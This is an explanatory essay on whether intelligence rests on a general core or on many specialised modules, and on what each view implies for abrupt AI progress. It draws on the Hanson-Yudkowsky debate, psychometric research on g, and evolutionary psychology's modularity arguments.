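# One general architecture or many specialised tools: what the structure of intelligence implies for sudden AI progress

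## The question and the terms it uses

Forecasts of how abruptly artificial intelligence will advance often depend on a view of what intelligence consists of. Some psychologists and AI researchers hold that human intelligence comes mostly from a single general-purpose mechanism, while others hold that it comes from a large collection of specialised mechanisms and learned skills. If one mechanism accounts for most of intelligence, a team that discovered it might take AI from weak to very capable in a short time. If intelligence depends on thousands of parts, AI would have to gain its abilities piece by piece, and no single discovery would matter very much.

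The best-known argument over this question was between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They argued in posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared at the time, from June to December 2008, and debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

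In a debate at Jane Street, Yudkowsky argued for the motion that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving AI, in a loop) would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry did in their time. He pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds some deep insights to what others have already published and builds a program clever enough to reprogram itself. Hanson thought this possible but improbable, because the program would start with almost no knowledge and would have to outcompete the rest of the world.

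Hanson's summary of the evening, *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, which Hanson attributed to the usual advantage of contrarians. He thought the key issue was "how chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking in general are. Insights are chunky if they come in a few large lumps, and powerful if finding one gives a team a big lead. If a team built an AI around such an insight, the AI might search for the next one more efficiently than all the other teams combined, rebuild itself, search again, and after a few weeks know more than everyone else put together. If the first insight were powerful enough, it alone would give the AI that lead. Hanson did not count advantages that every team has anyway, such as fast silicon and code that a program can edit.

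He expected such insights to be rare, because most of the value in innovation comes from many small improvements. Yudkowsky expected that some were still to be found, partly because humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees with nearly the same brain design.

### Three questions that run together

The exchange mixes at least three questions: what human intelligence consists of, what a capable AI will consist of, and whether progress towards that AI will be sudden. Psychologists and neuroscientists have evidence on the human mind. Engineers choose the design of an AI and need not copy the brain. Whether progress will be sudden is a forecasting question, for which the history of other technologies is also evidence.

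People easily slide from one of these to another. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky pointed to his head and spoke of "this algorithm". Hanson's reply made three different points in about four sentences, though it sounds like a single thought. He said that there are millions of algorithms in there, which is a claim about human minds, and that laptops were slowly coming to include more of them, which is a claim about how AI gets built. He then asked whether entire heads would go into the laptops all at once or a bit at a time, which is a question about pace.

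The answers can differ, though, because a machine need not do a task the way people do it. A human chess player uses the same brain for chess and for filling in a tax return, while the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 could only play chess.

Hanson supplied a case where structure and pace come apart as well. He thought the likeliest route from brains to machines was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain and run a detailed computer model of it. He also granted that emulation has a sharp threshold. An almost correct emulation is useless, and a correct one works as well as a person does. Here a mind with, on his own account, an enormous number of parts would arrive all at once. (He still doubted that this would hand the world to one team, since he expected the computing to be expensive when the rest of the technology was ready.)

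### Architecture and content

Hanson described the dispute as partly about "architecture" versus "content". Architecture is the overall design by which a system learns and thinks, and content is the knowledge, skills and special methods it holds.

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a program feeds it an example, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples, and nobody writes the rules that the network ends up using. A large language model is a network that developers first train to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a huge body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Most such models use a layout called the transformer, which researchers at Google published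 in 2017. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant each earlier word is and draws information from those words accordingly. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regular relations between a model's error and its number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the computing power used to train it.

The core of the program that trains a model might be a few thousand lines of code, which specify the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting it. The same lines can produce a model that translates when run on French and English prose, or one that writes code when run on computer code. These lines and the layout they specify are the architecture. The vocabulary, grammar and programming tricks that a model learns are content, which is stored in its parameters.

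In 2008 nobody had a system like this to point to. Hanson's example then was Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team entered common-sense knowledge by hand, on the theory that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. The boundary between architecture and content is also not always clear. In the 2011 debate Hanson said he would call most of what might make a head more powerful "content", where Yudkowsky might call it "architecture". He added that a design consisting of a million little pieces is a kind of content anyway. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the number and size of the pieces, whatever they are called.

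A general core is a single mechanism that a mind uses in all domains and that is mainly responsible for its intelligent behaviour. A module is a part of the mind specialised for one kind of problem, such as recognising faces. Some definitions also require that a module be innate, or that information from the rest of the mind not reach it, while others drop one or both conditions. Massive modularity is the thesis that the whole mind, including reasoning, consists largely of modules.

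The same system can have a general core at one level and a set of modules at another. For example, one general training procedure might produce a network in which separate parts handle arithmetic, rhyme and French verbs. Someone who asks whether intelligence is "one thing or many" therefore has to say whether they mean how a system learns or how it works once trained.

### Jumps, and what they are jumps in

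A jump, or discontinuity, is a gain in capability much larger and faster than the previous trend implied. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures the size of a jump by how many years progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same gain. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) counts a 2007 advance on one long-running rating list for chess programs as a discontinuity worth a bit over five years. It finds that advances worth more than about ten years are rare on measures that people care about. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, uses much the same idea and counts a steep enough rise as a discontinuity even if the curve is mathematically continuous.

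Both definitions require a measure of progress, and the same change can be abrupt on one measure but smooth on another. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but AI Impacts notes that they were not obviously a jump in cost-effectiveness. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives an admittedly cartoonish example from AI, in which more computing power raises a language model's accuracy on a test from 99% to 99.9%, exactly as the trend predicted. Yet the larger model can plan over a year, while the smaller one could plan over a day. As a result, the larger model can run a company, while the smaller one could write news articles.

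In practice the vertical axis is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers: a few hundred exam questions, say, or a batch of software faults to repair. A score measures how a system did on those tasks under those conditions. Reading it as a measure of something broader takes a further assumption, namely that success on these tasks goes along with success on others. For people the assumption has decent support. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a finding that psychologists call the positive manifold, and they summarise what the scores have in common with a statistical dimension, the general factor or g. (g is a fact about scores. It is not the same thing as a general core, which would be a mechanism, and the existence of the one doesn't establish the other.)

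The assumption is shakier for AI systems. Many have a jagged profile, excelling at some tasks and failing at others that people find no harder. Transfer, the extent to which training on one kind of task improves performance on another, has to be measured case by case. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that an excellent result on an IQ test cannot justify assumptions about an AI's broad capacities outside that domain, and that failure at a seemingly obvious task doesn't show a lack of general intelligence. Hanson raised a version of this worry in 2008, when he asked whether a single "smarts" parameter could summarise most of what diverse AIs can do. If it can't, a description of "a jump in intelligence" is incomplete unless it specifies which abilities improved.

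### A jump is not an intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. He called the result an intelligence explosion. This feedback loop differs from a jump in its cause and often in its shape. AI Impacts observes that the loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step comes only a little faster than the last, but if it sped up enough it might look much like one to the people living through it.

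An explosion and a jump can each happen without the other. There could be an explosion without a jump if AI did a tenth of the work of AI research one year, a fifth the next and half a few years later. Progress would keep accelerating, but no system would leap ahead of the trend. There could be a jump without an explosion if capability leapt on the day the first working brain emulation was switched on, but the emulated researchers found AI just as hard to improve as the living ones did. Progress would then return to roughly its old pace.

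*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* sorts some well-known positions along these lines. It describes Yudkowsky as expecting both a jump and an explosion, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as expecting an explosion without a jump. Hanson expects neither, but he does expect the economy to double every few weeks or months once machines can do nearly all the mental work people do, so "gradual" in this debate does not imply "slow".

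In the basement scenario, an insight puts one team ahead, and a loop then improves its AI further. The two ideas are easy to confuse partly because this scenario contains both. The structure of intelligence bears most directly on the insight. Whether a loop takes off depends largely on other things, such as how quickly further improvements get harder to find and whether research has to wait for physical processes that can't be sped up.

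### The two inferences

AI Impacts gives the simplest version of the argument from a general core to a sudden jump, which it calls "one algorithm". If a technology is simple, people might discover it in a few steps, perhaps one. If it is also valuable, each step should bring a huge gain on some measure that matters. Intelligence, the argument goes, is both simple and valuable. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* presents a more extreme version, in which a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, "with nothing in-between", and any system that has it is qualitatively more capable than every system that came before.

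The few-insights view is a related but weaker position, on which only a small number of major ideas separate a weak AI from one as general as a human. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, "few" roughly means at most two new paradigms as large as deep learning and at most nine lesser breakthroughs about the size of the transformer. Its authors admit that they had not settled on a definition of a breakthrough, so I'd treat these numbers only as an illustration.

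The opposite argument is that if a mind is a collection of many separate abilities, AI can only improve gradually, because somebody has to build or train each one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Hanson's view with the Industrial Revolution, in which gears made steam engines possible, steam engines made railways possible, and various people improved various things over decades.

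Neither inference is obviously valid. AI Impacts points out that if deep learning is already the one algorithm, most of what remains is adding hardware, which people would ordinarily expect to give continuous progress. And a system of many parts can still arrive suddenly if the other parts achieve little until a missing part is added.

Writers in this debate call a claim a crux if changing your mind about it would change your mind about the larger question. One crux in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* is whether the last step towards very capable AI supplies a missing part. If it does, the model predicts a large jump at that step. If it doesn't, and software is holding AI back, the prediction depends on how many breakthroughs remain. Whether the human mind has a general core is a crux only for someone who already accepts one of the two inferences. Someone who thinks AI will improve smoothly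 however general its design could change their mind completely about the brain without changing their forecast.

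## The case that human intelligence has a general core

The case for a general core begins with test scores. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared preparatory-school boys' ranks in Classics, French, English and mathematics, adjusted for age. He also obtained a ranking of their musical ability and tested how well they could tell pitches apart. He plucked pairs of notes on a single-stringed instrument, some differing by only one vibration per second, and each boy wrote down which was higher.

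Boys who did well in Classics tended to do well in French, as one would expect, but they also tended to be better at telling two notes apart. The table gives the correlations Spearman observed, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means one ranking predicts the other perfectly. The music and pitch figures come from the 22 boys who took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
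|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 1 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1 |

Every correlation in the table is positive, a small example of the positive manifold. A psychologist today might extract a general factor from the table by putting the six sets of scores on the same scale and adding up each boy's six scores. A subject's correlation with this total is the sum of its column divided by the square root of the sum of all 36 numbers. The Classics column adds up to 4.60 and the whole table to 24.42, whose square root is 4.94, so Classics correlates 0.93 with the total, while Music correlates 0.73.

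Next, we make a new total, weighting each subject in proportion to its correlation with the old one, and repeat until the weights stop changing. The final total is the first principal component, the weighted sum that accounts for the largest share of the variance (the spread in the scores). The subjects' correlations with it, called loadings, are 0.94 for Classics, 0.89 for French, 0.84 for English, 0.80 for maths, 0.74 for pitch and 0.72 for music. The average of the squared loadings is 0.68, so this component accounts for 68% of the variance in the table.

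Any table of positive correlations will yield a component like this, so the arithmetic discovers nothing by itself. What needs explaining is that the correlations are all positive, and that they have a particular pattern. If a single factor produced all of them, each correlation would be the product of two loadings, and any two columns would be proportional. The Classics column is 1.24 times the maths column in the French row, 1.22 times in the English row and 1.24 times in the music row. (It is 1.47 times in the pitch row, so the fit isn't perfect.)

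Spearman saw the same regularity in the nearly constant ordering of the subjects. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He also claimed that general intelligence and general sensory discrimination coincide, which went well beyond his data. After correcting for measurement error at a village school, he put the correlation between them at 1.01, which is impossible. The correction divided by small, uncertain numbers from 24 children. The positive correlations have held up much better than his claim that the two abilities coincide.

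### How large the factor is, and whether it is always the same one

The general factor explains less of the variance in larger and more varied sets of tests than it does in Spearman's six subjects. Published figures mostly fall between about 40% and 60%. The review *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) puts the typical figure at around 40%. The remaining variance is shared within narrower groups of tests or is specific to single tests.

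The standard picture of how these levels fit together comes largely from the American psychologist John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 data sets in 1993. He arranged abilities in a three-level hierarchy, with narrow skills such as remembering a string of digits at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle, and g at the top. The two broad abilities most relevant here are fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is the ability to use what one has already learned. Some researchers think that fluid intelligence and g are the same thing.

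Carroll granted that the choice of tests affects g to some degree, and Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) examined how much in *Just one g*. They had scores from 436 adults, many of them twins who had grown up apart, on three sets of tests designed by different people with different ideas of what intelligence involves. The first had 14 tests, including spelling and mechanical knowledge, the second had 17, including mental rotation and inventing new uses for objects, and the third was the 11-part Wechsler adult IQ test. They extracted a general factor from each set, and the correlations between the three factors were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

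Some of the same researchers repeated the exercise with five sets of tests in *Still just 1 g* (2008). The agreement is not always quite so close: in *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests* (2013), Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 in three comparisons but 0.89 and 0.92 in two others. All these correlations are between estimated factors, after the statistical model has removed measurement error and whatever is peculiar to single tests, so a person's actual scores on two IQ tests will agree less well. Still, psychologists keep finding nearly the same dimension when they use a broad enough set of tests, which makes it hard to argue that g is an accident of test selection.

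Burkart and colleagues report that the general factor, g, also predicts school achievement, job performance and health, and does so better than specific abilities do on their own. It correlates with brain size and cortical thickness, although they describe it as a property of the whole system rather than of any one place in the brain. Believers in a general core take these findings as a sign that the factor reflects something real in how people think. Whether it must is a separate dispute, because some explanations of the factor involve no single mechanism.

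### Working memory and control

The leading candidate for the mechanism is working memory and the executive functions that control it. Working memory holds information in mind while a person does something with it, as in adding 47 and 38 without paper. Executive functions direct attention, keep track of goals and suppress responses that would get in the way.

*The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning* (Chiappe and MacDonald, 2003) collects much of the evidence for this idea. One team found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between a working memory factor and a reasoning factor. Burkart and colleagues give a lower average of 0.72 for working memory and g, which is still high for psychology. The link seems to depend on control of attention, not just storage. In a 1999 study, tasks that required people to control their attention predicted g, while simple memory for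 lists of words did not.

In one task with almost no intellectual content, a cue appears on one side of a screen and the person has to look the other way. People with low working memory capacity were worse at stopping themselves from looking at the cue. It makes sense for this ability to go along with arithmetic and reading if all three depend on keeping a goal in mind despite distraction, but it would be odd if the mind handled each with an entirely separate device.

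Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing shape, is among the best single measures of g. Scores correlated 0.77 with performance on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move discs between pegs. The two tasks look different, but both require people to set subgoals and remember which ones are done.

Correlations like these can't show that working memory makes people reason well, but experiments that interfere with it provide stronger evidence. People who had to produce random numbers aloud while solving analogies gave fewer answers based on relations between things and more based on surface resemblance. Attempts to raise intelligence by training working memory have had less clear results. Burkart and colleagues report gains in some studies, but not every procedure works, and people may only be learning better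 strategies.

Executive control also can't be the whole of general intelligence. Burkart and colleagues point out that keeping one's attention on a problem does not supply the logic needed to solve it.

### The multiple demand network

John Duncan, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, has looked for the parts of the brain that do this work. In a 1995 study, he and his colleagues compared people with damage to the frontal lobes, the region behind the forehead, with healthy people who had similar scores for crystallised intelligence. Both groups took the Culture Fair Test, which uses shapes and patterns to measure fluid intelligence. Chiappe and MacDonald report that the patients scored 20 to 60 points lower. The damage had left their knowledge largely intact but severely impaired their ability to deal with something new.

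Duncan's team later traced part of the problem to what they called goal neglect, in which a patient could understand an instruction but fail to act on it. Other researchers found that people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, struggled with problems that required combining several relations.

Duncan later used the name "multiple demand" network for a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes (the latter are towards the top and back of the head) that become more active during many kinds of demanding task. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher scanned people doing harder and easier versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring misleading information. They analysed each brain separately, because averaging across people can blur neighbouring regions into one. Within individual brains, the same frontal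 and parietal areas were more active during the harder versions of very different tasks. Some of these areas were right next to specialised ones.

This is probably the most direct evidence that the human brain has general-purpose machinery. It doesn't establish that the machinery does only one thing, because even a small patch in a brain scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and different groups of them could handle different tasks. The network also spans several regions in two lobes, so "a general core" here would mean a system of cooperating regions.

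### The argument from new problems

Chiappe and MacDonald also argue for a general core without relying on test scores. They accept that evolution builds modules for problems that recurred over many generations, such as recognising faces or finding the way home. A module connects a characteristic input to a characteristic output. A new problem has no characteristic input, and evolution could not have built in a solution to it. But people solve new problems all the time, so Chiappe and MacDonald conclude that the mind must contain mechanisms that are not tied to any particular kind of problem.

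They think some animals have such mechanisms too. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat from a perch on long strings, out of reach of his ravens. Some of the birds worked out how to pull up a length of string with the beak, hold it down with a foot, and pull again. Grabbing and holding may well be innate, but the sequence was new. Heinrich reported that the birds found the solution suddenly, without long trial and error, and that they would not pull up a string tied to a rock.

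Chiappe and MacDonald's main example in people is analogy. Someone who knows that water waves bounce off a wall can guess that sound will do the same. This means connecting two subjects that a specialised device would keep apart, and people can do it with practically any pair. Reading is a similar case. Children learn to speak without much effort, but reading is a recent invention and usually takes years of teaching. Chiappe and MacDonald report that reading skill correlates about 0.6 to 0.7 with IQ.

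An obvious difficulty is that a purely general problem-solver would not know which problems to solve, because nothing would make one possible action more relevant than another. Chiappe and MacDonald answer that humans evolved specific goals without fixed ways of reaching them. A child knows from its hunger that it needs food, and knows it has succeeded when the hunger goes away. To get the food, it can cry, copy somebody, remember what worked yesterday or make a plan. On their account, general mechanisms could only have evolved alongside specialised motives.

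Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that natural selection could not have produced an adaptation to novelty, because selection works only on conditions that recur and a truly new problem has not occurred before. He notes that Chiappe and MacDonald themselves assume recurrence when they define an adaptation as something that helped survival and reproduction with "sufficient frequency". He proposes that problems that look new share abstract features that recur constantly, such as similarity, cause and effect, and things tending to vary together. Evolution could have built specialised mechanisms for each of these.

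Koenigshofer seems right that natural selection can shape a mechanism only if something in the environment recurs. But his alternative changes the account of how general intelligence evolved more than the account of what it does. A mechanism specialised for cause and effect would be useful for hunting, cooking and repairing an engine, and most people would call a mechanism with that range of uses general. On his view, though, there would probably be several such mechanisms, one or more for each kind of abstract relation.

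Defenders of massive modularity can also reply that modules solve new problems by working together, or that a further module evaluates what the others produce. Chiappe and MacDonald answer that a "module" able to judge inferences on any subject is a general mechanism under another name. The disagreement is then partly about words, but the argument does support the claim that some part of the mind can work on material from many domains, including domains that did not exist when the brain evolved.

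### General factors in other animals

If general mechanisms are useful to any animal in a changing environment, other species should have them too. One way to check is to give many members of a species different tasks and see whether the same individuals tend to do well on all of them.

Mice provide the best evidence. Researchers usually test them on five tasks, including learning a maze, telling odours apart and learning to avoid an unpleasant event. Burkart and colleagues find that a general factor usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the variance, close to their figure for humans. The factor also resembles the human one in some ways. Mice with high scores have better working memory and selective attention, and do better on separate tests of reasoning, including one in which a mouse has to infer what an unfamiliar item stands for by ruling out the familiar ones. Differences in fearfulness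 or physical ability do not seem to explain the factor. However, a 2003 study of 60 mice did not find a general factor.

For other animals the evidence is thinner:

- **Monkeys.** A first component accounted for 48% of the variance among 30 rhesus macaques, and a study of 22 cotton-top tamarins also found a general factor.
- **Chimpanzees.** One team tested 106 chimpanzees and found two factors with no general one. Another tested 99 on a similar set of tasks and did find a general factor. It was about 53% heritable, and the results held up when the team retested most of the animals two years later.
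- **Dogs and birds.** A general factor accounted for 17% of the variance among 68 border collies and 34% among 16 New Zealand robins. Two studies of bowerbirds gave 27.5% and 44%.

The first chimpanzee team also tested 105 two-year-old children and found no general factor in them either. Since other evidence for g in humans is so strong, the chimpanzee result may be due more to the tests than to the chimpanzees. Burkart and colleagues suggest that the social tasks, which human IQ tests usually leave out, contributed to the result, but they admit that these tasks don't fully explain it.

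The bird figures need particular caution. With six tasks, a first component must account for at least a sixth of the variance even if the tasks are unrelated, and chance correlations in a small sample push that figure up considerably. The 44% came from only 11 bowerbirds, so it is weak evidence for a general factor.

Burkart and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish whether a factor of this kind amounts to general intelligence, especially in primates. Many of their critics doubt that it does. The journal published 28 commentaries alongside the review. One of the most basic objections came from Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), who argued in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that the review confuses the pattern of differences between individuals with the range of problems that a mental process can handle. In their view, general intelligence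 is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", so nobody can infer from it how the mind works or how it evolved.

The objection is serious for any argument that infers a shared mechanism directly from a shared factor. It is weaker against the mouse studies, where researchers have also linked the factor to attention, memory and reasoning. Even in those studies, a link between two measurements does not identify the process behind both.

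### How many mechanisms the view requires

People who hold this view claim that we use some of the same mental machinery for very different tasks. They think it matters most when a task is new and difficult, and that differences in how well it works explain much of why some people do better than others at tasks of all kinds.

Few researchers who argue for a general core claim that the mind has no other mechanisms. Chiappe and MacDonald call their position a middle ground and agree that humans could not have evolved as "nothing but general-purpose problem solvers". They count language and face recognition among the specialised systems. They also think that some simple kinds of learning, such as associating a bell with food, are general in scope but have nothing to do with g, so on their account the mind has more than one general mechanism.

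Burkart and colleagues add that a general ability can itself produce specialised ones. Someone learning algebra works slowly and with effort at first, but later applies the rules automatically. They call such a skill a secondary module because it is fast and effortless, like an innate module, but learned. Research on practice fits this. In one set of studies, g predicted how well people did early in learning a skill, but its influence disappeared with enough practice if the task stayed much the same.

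A figure such as 40% describes differences between people, not how much of a person's thinking the core does. If everybody had an identical general mechanism, it would contribute nothing to those differences, however much of their thinking depended on it. A large general factor could come from one mechanism or from several that vary together, a possibility Spearman left open when he added "or group of Functions". None of these authors has shown that a single mechanism is responsible for most intelligent thinking, and most of them don't claim that it is.

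## The case that the mind is made of many specialised parts

The modern debate about mental modules began with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), a book by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor divided the mind into input systems, which turn signals from the senses into a description of the world, and central systems, which decide what to believe and what to do. He argued that input systems are modular, and he counted the understanding of language among them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine features that modules tend to have:

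1. A module handles a narrow range of subject matter.
2. It runs automatically. An English speaker can't hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps.
4. It is fast, usually taking half a second or less.
5. It cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind, a property that Fodor called informational encapsulation.
6. Its outputs are fairly simple. Vision might deliver "dog" but not "proton".
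7. It has its own fixed circuitry in the brain.
8. It breaks down in characteristic ways.
9. It develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order.

A system could count as a module without having all nine, but encapsulation was close to essential. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system can't use the measurement.

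Fodor thought central systems could not work like this. Someone wondering whether the neighbours are away might consider their closed curtains, the school calendar and a remark a cousin made last week. Nobody could list in advance every fact that might matter. People also judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe, and a system cut off from most of a person's knowledge could not do that. Fodor therefore held that the mind has modules at the periphery and something general at the centre. He was pessimistic about ever explaining the centre, and proposed a mock law that the more a mental process draws on everything a person knows, the less anybody understands it.

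### From perception to the whole mind

Other researchers soon dropped Fodor's limit. The best known were the anthropologist Dan Sperber, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the philosopher Peter Carruthers, and Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology. They argued for massive modularity, the view that reasoning and decision-making also depend on specialised mechanisms.

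Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, took up a suggestion by the nineteenth-century psychologist William James that people behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts, not fewer. They also warned against judging the mind's structure by how thinking feels. Seeing your mother walk across a room feels like one simple act, but the brain uses separate circuits for shape, motion, distance, colour and faces. Reasoning might likewise feel like a single ability because people are aware of its results but not of the processes that produce them.

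Supporters of the thesis differ over how far it goes. Sperber (2001), in *In defense of massive modularity*, described his own 1994 proposal as "an extremist thesis", while Carruthers, in *Moderately Massive Modularity*, argued that the mind is "massively, but by no means wholly, modular". They also define modules more loosely than Fodor did. Carruthers accepted that the thesis would be implausible if every module had to meet Fodor's criteria, and he dropped several of them, including encapsulation, speed and innateness.

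### The arguments and their premises

One argument for massive modularity starts from the variety of problems that our ancestors faced:

1. Natural selection shaped the mind to solve problems that recurred over many generations, such as finding food, choosing a mate and avoiding predators.
2. A specialised mechanism solves a problem of this kind faster and more reliably than a general one.
3. So natural selection probably produced a mind made of many specialised mechanisms.

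Cosmides and Tooby argue that a mechanism that does one job well can be useless for another. A saw is bad at turning screws, a liver can't pump blood, and the circuits a woman uses to choose food would serve her badly in choosing a partner. They also say that evolved mechanisms come with "crib sheets", meaning built-in information about a domain. Babies less than ten minutes old turn towards face-like patterns more than towards scrambled versions, and babies of two and a half months are surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another.

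The second premise is the weak point. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that a few general devices with access to a library of specialised programs might do just as well, much as one student can use ten crib sheets in an exam. The argument gives good reason to think that a capable mind needs a lot of information about particular domains, but much less reason to think that each domain needs its own mechanism.

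A different argument concerns the number of possibilities that a learner has to consider:

1. Any set of observations fits an enormous number of explanations, and most situations allow an enormous number of actions.
2. A learner without built-in assumptions has no way to narrow these down.
3. Nobody has time to check them all.
4. So the mind must have built-in assumptions about particular domains.

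If a child could do any of ten things at each moment, there would be ten billion possible sequences of ten actions. A new word also has many possible meanings. When an adult points at an unfamiliar animal and says its name, the word could refer to the animal's ear, its colour or the act of running. Toddlers assume it refers to the whole animal.

It does seem right that a learner with no assumptions at all would learn nothing. But the conclusion adds that the assumptions concern particular domains, and some useful assumptions are very general, for instance that simple explanations are more likely or that similar things behave alike. A language model begins training with random parameters and no grammar, yet ends up producing grammatical sentences. (It trains on far more text than a child ever hears, so children may still need more help from their genes.)

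Carruthers used a version of this argument to argue that each mental process must lack access to some of what the mind knows. Samuels replied that a process could have access to all of it, as long as it consulted only a part.

Supporters also argue from the way evolution works:

1. Natural selection builds complex systems in small steps.
2. It can do this only if it can change one part without disrupting the others.
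3. The mind is a complex system that natural selection built.
4. So the mind consists of parts that can change separately.

Cosmides and Tooby write that evolution added the brain's circuits cumulatively, each because it improved behaviour. But many biological traits can't change separately. The number of lungs an animal has depends on the same developmental process that makes its left and right sides match, and there is evidence that brain areas can't easily change size independently either. Natural selection can also improve something that many abilities share. Better blood supply to the brain, for example, might help with all of them.

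Some supporters also argue that human minds are modular because they are extensions of animal minds, which are modular. But even if no single small extension made the mind much less modular, a long series of them might have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that compelling general arguments for massive modularity "are hard to come by", so the case rests largely on experiments and evidence from the brain.

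### The Wason selection task

The experiment that supporters cite most often uses a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. In the version that *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* describes, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, T, 4 and 7. The rule is that if there is an A on one side, there is a 4 on the other. You have to work out which cards you must turn over to check whether they follow the rule.

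The answer is A and 7. The A breaks the rule if there isn't a 4 behind it, and the 7 breaks the rule if there is an A behind it. The 4 can't break the rule, because the rule allows other letters to go with a 4 too. Typically only about 10% of people get this right. Most choose the A alone or the A and the 4.

Now suppose the rule is "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 18", and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 24-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. *Reason and less* puts the success rate at roughly 6% for arbitrary rules and 80% for rules like this one.

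Both puzzles have the same logical form, so a general ability to reason about "if" should handle them equally well. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, explained the difference by proposing that people have an evolved mechanism for reasoning about social contracts, in which someone may take a benefit only if they meet a requirement. Cooperation can't last if cheats go unnoticed, so natural selection would have favoured people who could spot them. She also tested unfamiliar rules. In one story, the men of a tribe could eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, only if they had a facial tattoo, and most people still chose the right cards.

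In a 1992 study, Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug used the rule "if you have worked for 15 years then you receive a pension". People who took the worker's point of view tended to look for employers who had withheld a pension, and people who took the employer's tended to look for employees who had received a pension without earning it. Both groups saw the same wording, but they chose different cards depending on who they thought might be cheating.

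Drawing on this research, Cosmides and Tooby (2015) argued that an animal with a powerful general intelligence would not need a special mechanism for social exchange, so if people have one, their general intelligence must be relatively weak. This doesn't quite follow, because the special mechanism might have evolved before general intelligence did, or might be useful even alongside a powerful general intelligence because it is quicker and takes less effort.

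### A rival explanation of the results

The two kinds of puzzle differ in the type of rule as well as in whether they involve cheating. The anthropologist Scott Atran pointed out in *A cheater-detection module?* that people usually fail when they have to check whether a descriptive rule is true, but succeed with rules about what someone must do.

Sperber believes in massive modularity but doubts that the task detects a cheater module. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, argue that people hardly reason about the cards. Understanding the story gives them a sense of which cases matter, and they choose the cards that fit. In the bar, an under-age drinker is easy to imagine and obviously matters, whereas in the letter puzzle the case that comes to mind is an A with a 4.

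If that is right, people should answer correctly when given a good story, even if it involves no social contract. Sperber and his colleagues invented a prince who claims that everybody of working age in his country has a job. An unemployed person of working age would prove him wrong and is easy to picture, and 70% of people chose the correct cards. When the prince claimed instead that everybody over 65 was without a job, only 25% did. Neither claim involves a benefit that someone could take by cheating.

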